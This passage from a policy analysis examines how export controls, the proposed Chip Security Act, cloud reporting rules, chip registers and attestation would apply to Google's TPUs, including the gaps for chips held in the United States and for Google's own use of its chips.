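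A system of 326 Ironwood chips is small by the standards of leading AI companies. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need about 190 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A company just below the rule's threshold could still fine-tune models and run them for many users. It could also try to spread its work across several sites, but the rule adds up the compute of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single unit. A customer who rented separately from several unconnected companies would be harder to catch.

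The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. If a foreign data centre starts to provide this much compute to such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain one. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute how far BIS can penalise past conduct.

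Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption depends on which program a customer runs, which is hard to check on a TPU. Recent TPUs contain special circuits for the large lookup tables that recommender systems use, but the same chips can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to know what its customers are running.

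A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to prohibited buyers in these countries. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The 2023 rule's licence requirements for many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still apply.

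### What the rule means for TPUs

The effect on Google depends first on where its TPUs are. Google is a US company, so it can send TPUs to its data centres in Singapore, for example, without a licence for that destination if it meets the reporting requirement. This exemption doesn't cover remote access. If Google rents more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to a Chinese company for anything other than recommender systems, it needs a licence, just as it would in Finland or Japan. Google already knows who pays to use its chips, but it now also has to identify the ultimate parent company of any large foreign customer.

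TPUs in the United States appear to fall outside the new control, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Shipping a TPU from Taiwan to Oklahoma is an import, and renting it out there moves no hardware. BIS describes its target as data centres in third countries, and although the preamble refers to data centres "wherever located", a chip can only be exported to a place outside the United States. Wiley also concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company could rent a whole Ironwood pod in the United States without a licence under this rule, but would need one to rent six cubes of the same chips in Japan. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to remove that difference.

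If the concern is the model that a Chinese developer trains, it makes little difference whether the chips are in the United States or abroad. There is still a case for treating the two differently, because US courts and agencies can reach an operator in the United States far more easily than one abroad. Google keeps a large share of its TPUs in the United States, so the gap in the controls could be large for TPUs.

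When Google sells TPUs, the new owners take on responsibility for export compliance. A sale to a US company for a US data centre, which covers most of the capacity promised to Anthropic, needs no export licence. When a buyer wants the chips abroad, the exporter has to find out whether the buyer will rent them to Chinese companies. After delivery, the buyer has to apply for a licence if its customers change, and Google may have no way of knowing about the change. Oracle will have to make the same checks on tenants in its foreign data centres if it offers TPUs there. Nvidia's chips have been difficult to track under these conditions, which will apply to more TPUs as sales grow.

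### Chinese users and stolen designs

Little is publicly known about Chinese companies' use of TPUs. Google does not publish a list of its TPU customers or their parent companies' nationalities, and the best-known cases of Chinese access to US chips involve Nvidia hardware. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia processors that they could not legally buy. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule and spoke of loopholes that China had exploited "for years", but did not mention TPUs.

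Using Gemini and using Chinese-made TPUs are both easy to confuse with renting Google's TPUs, but neither is evidence that a Chinese developer has trained a model on Google's chips. A company that sends questions to Gemini is paying for the output of a finished model that runs on Google's chips, and it cannot train its own model on them that way. Some Chinese companies, such as Zhonghao Xinying, sell their own processors, which they also call TPUs.

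The evidence that TPU designs have leaked is firmer. According to the US Justice Department, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the TPU's architecture, Google's GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still employed at Google, Ding discussed a senior post with one Chinese technology company and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

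The convictions do not establish that anyone built a chip from the files. A company would also need an advanced factory to do that, and US rules restrict access to those too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory outside China to presume that an advanced processor belongs in 3A090.a unless the designer or the chip meets certain conditions. The November 2026 rule leaves designers from China and other restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. But a Chinese company could apply the software and system designs in Ding's files to chips it already has, without TSMC's help.

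## What compute-governance proposals would require of TPUs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through chips. It contrasts chips with the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy and send abroad unnoticed. Chips are detectable, because training a large model takes a building full of them and a great deal of electricity. They are excludable, meaning someone can withhold them. They are quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and operations. Their supply chain is concentrated, so a government can reach most of the market through a few companies.

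TPUs fit this description best at the factory, where TSMC's production records cover both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Large TPU data centres are easy to see in satellite pictures, but Google runs both kinds of chip, and the pictures don't show how many there are of each.

Excludability, the ability to keep someone from using TPUs, depends on who that is. Google can easily deny a customer access. A government could stop new deliveries to Google itself, but the chips already installed would keep working unless Google obeyed an order to switch them off. Google can count its TPUs exactly, while outsiders can only estimate the number.

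Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Such concentration could make oversight easier, because an inspector could audit a few companies with fixed addresses and good records instead of tracking millions of chips through resellers. It could also make oversight harder, because a company that designs, owns and uses its chips avoids the checks that come with a sale, such as export licensing and questions about the buyer. Governments could tie legal obligations to possessing chips instead of selling them, but they would need a legal basis other than export law, which doesn't cover a chip that Google installs in Oklahoma and uses itself. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed compute governance can centralise power. A regulator that gets all its information from a few companies is poorly placed to challenge them.

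### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip. Owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would check the entries against the chips on site. The government would then know who held how much compute and could notice when chips went missing.

The first registry entry for an Nvidia GPU could come from its sale. Google sells few of its TPUs, so their first entry would have to come from TSMC or Broadcom, which delivers the finished chips. The regulator could compare the supplier's total with the number Google declared. Google would then have to report any later moves between its own buildings, because these produce no invoice.

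The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is narrower. It aims to stop smuggling to China by requiring a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. In that version, the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would choose which kinds to require. Periodic audits at the approved destination would count as a mechanism. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also lists periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States.

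The most demanding option is a location check by ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays.

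The bill's definitions cover TPUs. *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original text from Representative Huizenga's office, defines the covered chips by export category, including 3A090, and not by maker. The security-mechanism requirement depends on where a chip goes, not who owns it. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) applies it to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred to or within a foreign country". A TPU shipped from Taiwan to Google's own data centre in Finland would therefore need a security mechanism even though Google never sells it, but one shipped from Taiwan to Oklahoma would not, even if a foreign customer then rents it.

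The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and end user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Even a compulsory record would omit every TPU in the United States, and it could miss some abroad. According to a PolicyRisk summary, the bill as introduced would let the department demand the information from holders of export licences. Google, however, can send TPUs to some of its foreign data centres without a licence. The reports that the November 2026 rule requires for five countries could supply some of the missing information.

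Audits and certifications would work differently for TPUs than for GPUs. An auditor of exported GPUs checks a buyer that the chip's maker may barely know, whereas in a Google data centre the maker, exporter and end user are the same company. If Google could certify its own sites, certification would cost little but provide no assurance beyond Google's own claims. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so the owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Moving a pod of thousands of linked TPUs would be harder than moving a few servers, but an owner could still misreport what the pod was used for, and a location check would not reveal this.

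Whether location checks are practical is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. Nvidia did not confirm his account, which concerns its own chips, not TPUs. Google would need its own way to give each TPU a key and return a signed answer, although it already controls the servers and networks around most of its chips.

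The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October 2026. A month later, Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the final text, which Rehman expected in December.

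If the bill passed, the Commerce Department would have a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original version. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. Exporters would also have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering.

### Cloud companies as overseers

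Rules for cloud companies build on records the companies already keep. The company verifies who a customer is and who owns it, measures how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and reports to the government when that use passes a threshold. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

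Google is well placed to make such checks. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Staff could examine that many large accounts by hand. But some of these customers serve other companies, and Google may know little about the final users.

Google can also use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have used for training on its chips. A full Ironwood pod performs at most 4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 8 bits. A customer who rents one for 25 days, or 2.16 million seconds, can therefore perform at most 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Google can establish this without looking at the customer's data or knowing the utilisation. If the rental is long enough for the maximum to exceed the threshold, Google can't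 rule out a training run of that size, but it also can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model, trained many or answered users' questions. The bill also doesn't include chips that the customer rented elsewhere.

Checks on customers miss Google, the largest user of its own chips, because DeepMind does not have to open an account and prove its identity. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 addressed this by placing duties on developers and owners as well. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report it. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training had to report its location and total computing power. The cluster rule applied even to a company that designed its own chips and had never sold any. President Trump revoked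 the order in January 2025.

Precision complicates such a duty, as the cluster threshold shows. Three linked Ironwood pods would exceed the threshold at 8 bits. A single 8t pod exceeds it at 4 bits, with 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but would fall below it if its speed halves at 8 bits. The order did not specify a precision, so a new version would need to specify one.

Google's three roles as chip designer, cloud company and AI developer also create a conflict of interest. Under a reporting rule, Google would tell the government about training runs by Anthropic, a rival and major customer, and could have reasons to report too much or too little. Fixed thresholds would leave Google less room for judgement, and the government could ask the customer for the same figures and compare them. DeepMind is part of Google, so the government would have no second company to ask about its runs, and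 an auditor would need access to Google's internal records of which chips ran which jobs.

### Proving what a chip computed

A law or international agreement limiting certain training runs would need evidence of what chips computed, which location and billing records don't provide. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way to get it. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. They then repeat short stretches of those runs on hardware they trust and compare the results.

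Random checks work well if inspectors have a complete list of chips. Suppose a hidden training run uses 1 per cent of the chips, and examining any one of those chips would reveal it. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors can't select chips that aren't on the list, so this method depends on a register.

Researchers have designed such mechanisms with Nvidia's hardware in mind, and the engineering won't carry over to TPUs, which have different firmware, a different compiler and a different network. Google has not described any TPU function that stores fingerprints for an inspector, and only Google could add one. But the underlying method doesn't depend on Nvidia, and TPUs may even suit the part that involves repeating calculations. On many systems, a repeated calculation gives slightly different results because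 the chips add numbers in a different order. PaLM's developers reported that they could restart its training on TPUs from any saved copy and get bit-for-bit identical results, which would let inspectors look for an exact match. To do this independently, inspectors would need their own TPUs, which Google has begun to sell.

Attestation is the other main requirement. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the processor. When the processor starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software being loaded. A verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the fingerprint. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If both match, a genuine device is running the expected program. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes the benefit as assurance that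 the environment "has not been altered".

Google already offers attestation on some rented Nvidia GPUs. On 9 November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Google Cloud describes it as a system for confidential inference and small-scale training. The 8tx uses the same accelerator chip as the 8t, and the new protection depends partly on its host, the ordinary processor that prepares data and sends it to the TPU. That host is AMD's fifth-generation EPYC, whereas the 8t and 8i use Google's own Axion processor.

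Data is normally encrypted in storage and on the network, but a computer has to decrypt it to work on it (Dotson, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, 2026). The 8tx is meant to protect data while it is being processed. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes how this works. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Before a TPU can reach that memory directly, the system checks the TPU's identity and security settings. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU works on them. Google and AMD have not published key security details. The cloud provider or server maker has to switch on AMD's protections (EconoTimes, *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for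 Its Confidential TPU 8tx System*, 2026), so a customer needs proof that they are active.

Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure" (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Google will let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres. That could allow an AI developer to run its model on another company's premises without giving that company the weights.

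The 8tx assures a customer that nobody else can see its work, but a regulator wants to learn what the customer, or Google, has done. Attestation identifies the program that is running, but the same training program can produce a small translation model or a very large one, depending on the data and the number of steps. Attestation also describes the device at one moment, whereas a compute limit applies to a total over months, and it gives no information about chips that nobody asked to attest. Confidential computing could make oversight harder, because Google could no longer inspect a tenant's work when it suspected misuse, though it would still have the billing records.

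A regulator could use the same technology if it and the developer agreed on a program to run inside the protected area. The program could count the operations in each training run and release only a signed total, so the developer would not have to reveal its data or weights. Google has not announced such a function for the 8tx, which is intended for inference and small-scale training. The function would also be needed on the 8t and its successors, where the runs that a compute limit targets would take place.

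The signature is also harder to rely on when Google is the company under inspection. If Google makes the chip, issues its key and writes its firmware, an attestation about DeepMind's training is Google's statement about itself. AMD's role in the 8tx brings in a second company, which helps a domestic regulator somewhat but would help a Chinese inspector under an international agreement less, since both companies are American. The two governments might instead examine randomly chosen chips together, or repeat samples of declared work on machines that both had inspected. Google's existing TPUs would need a method like these in any case. In mid-November 2026 the 8tx was still "coming soon", and according to Google's documentation, customers could not yet attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.
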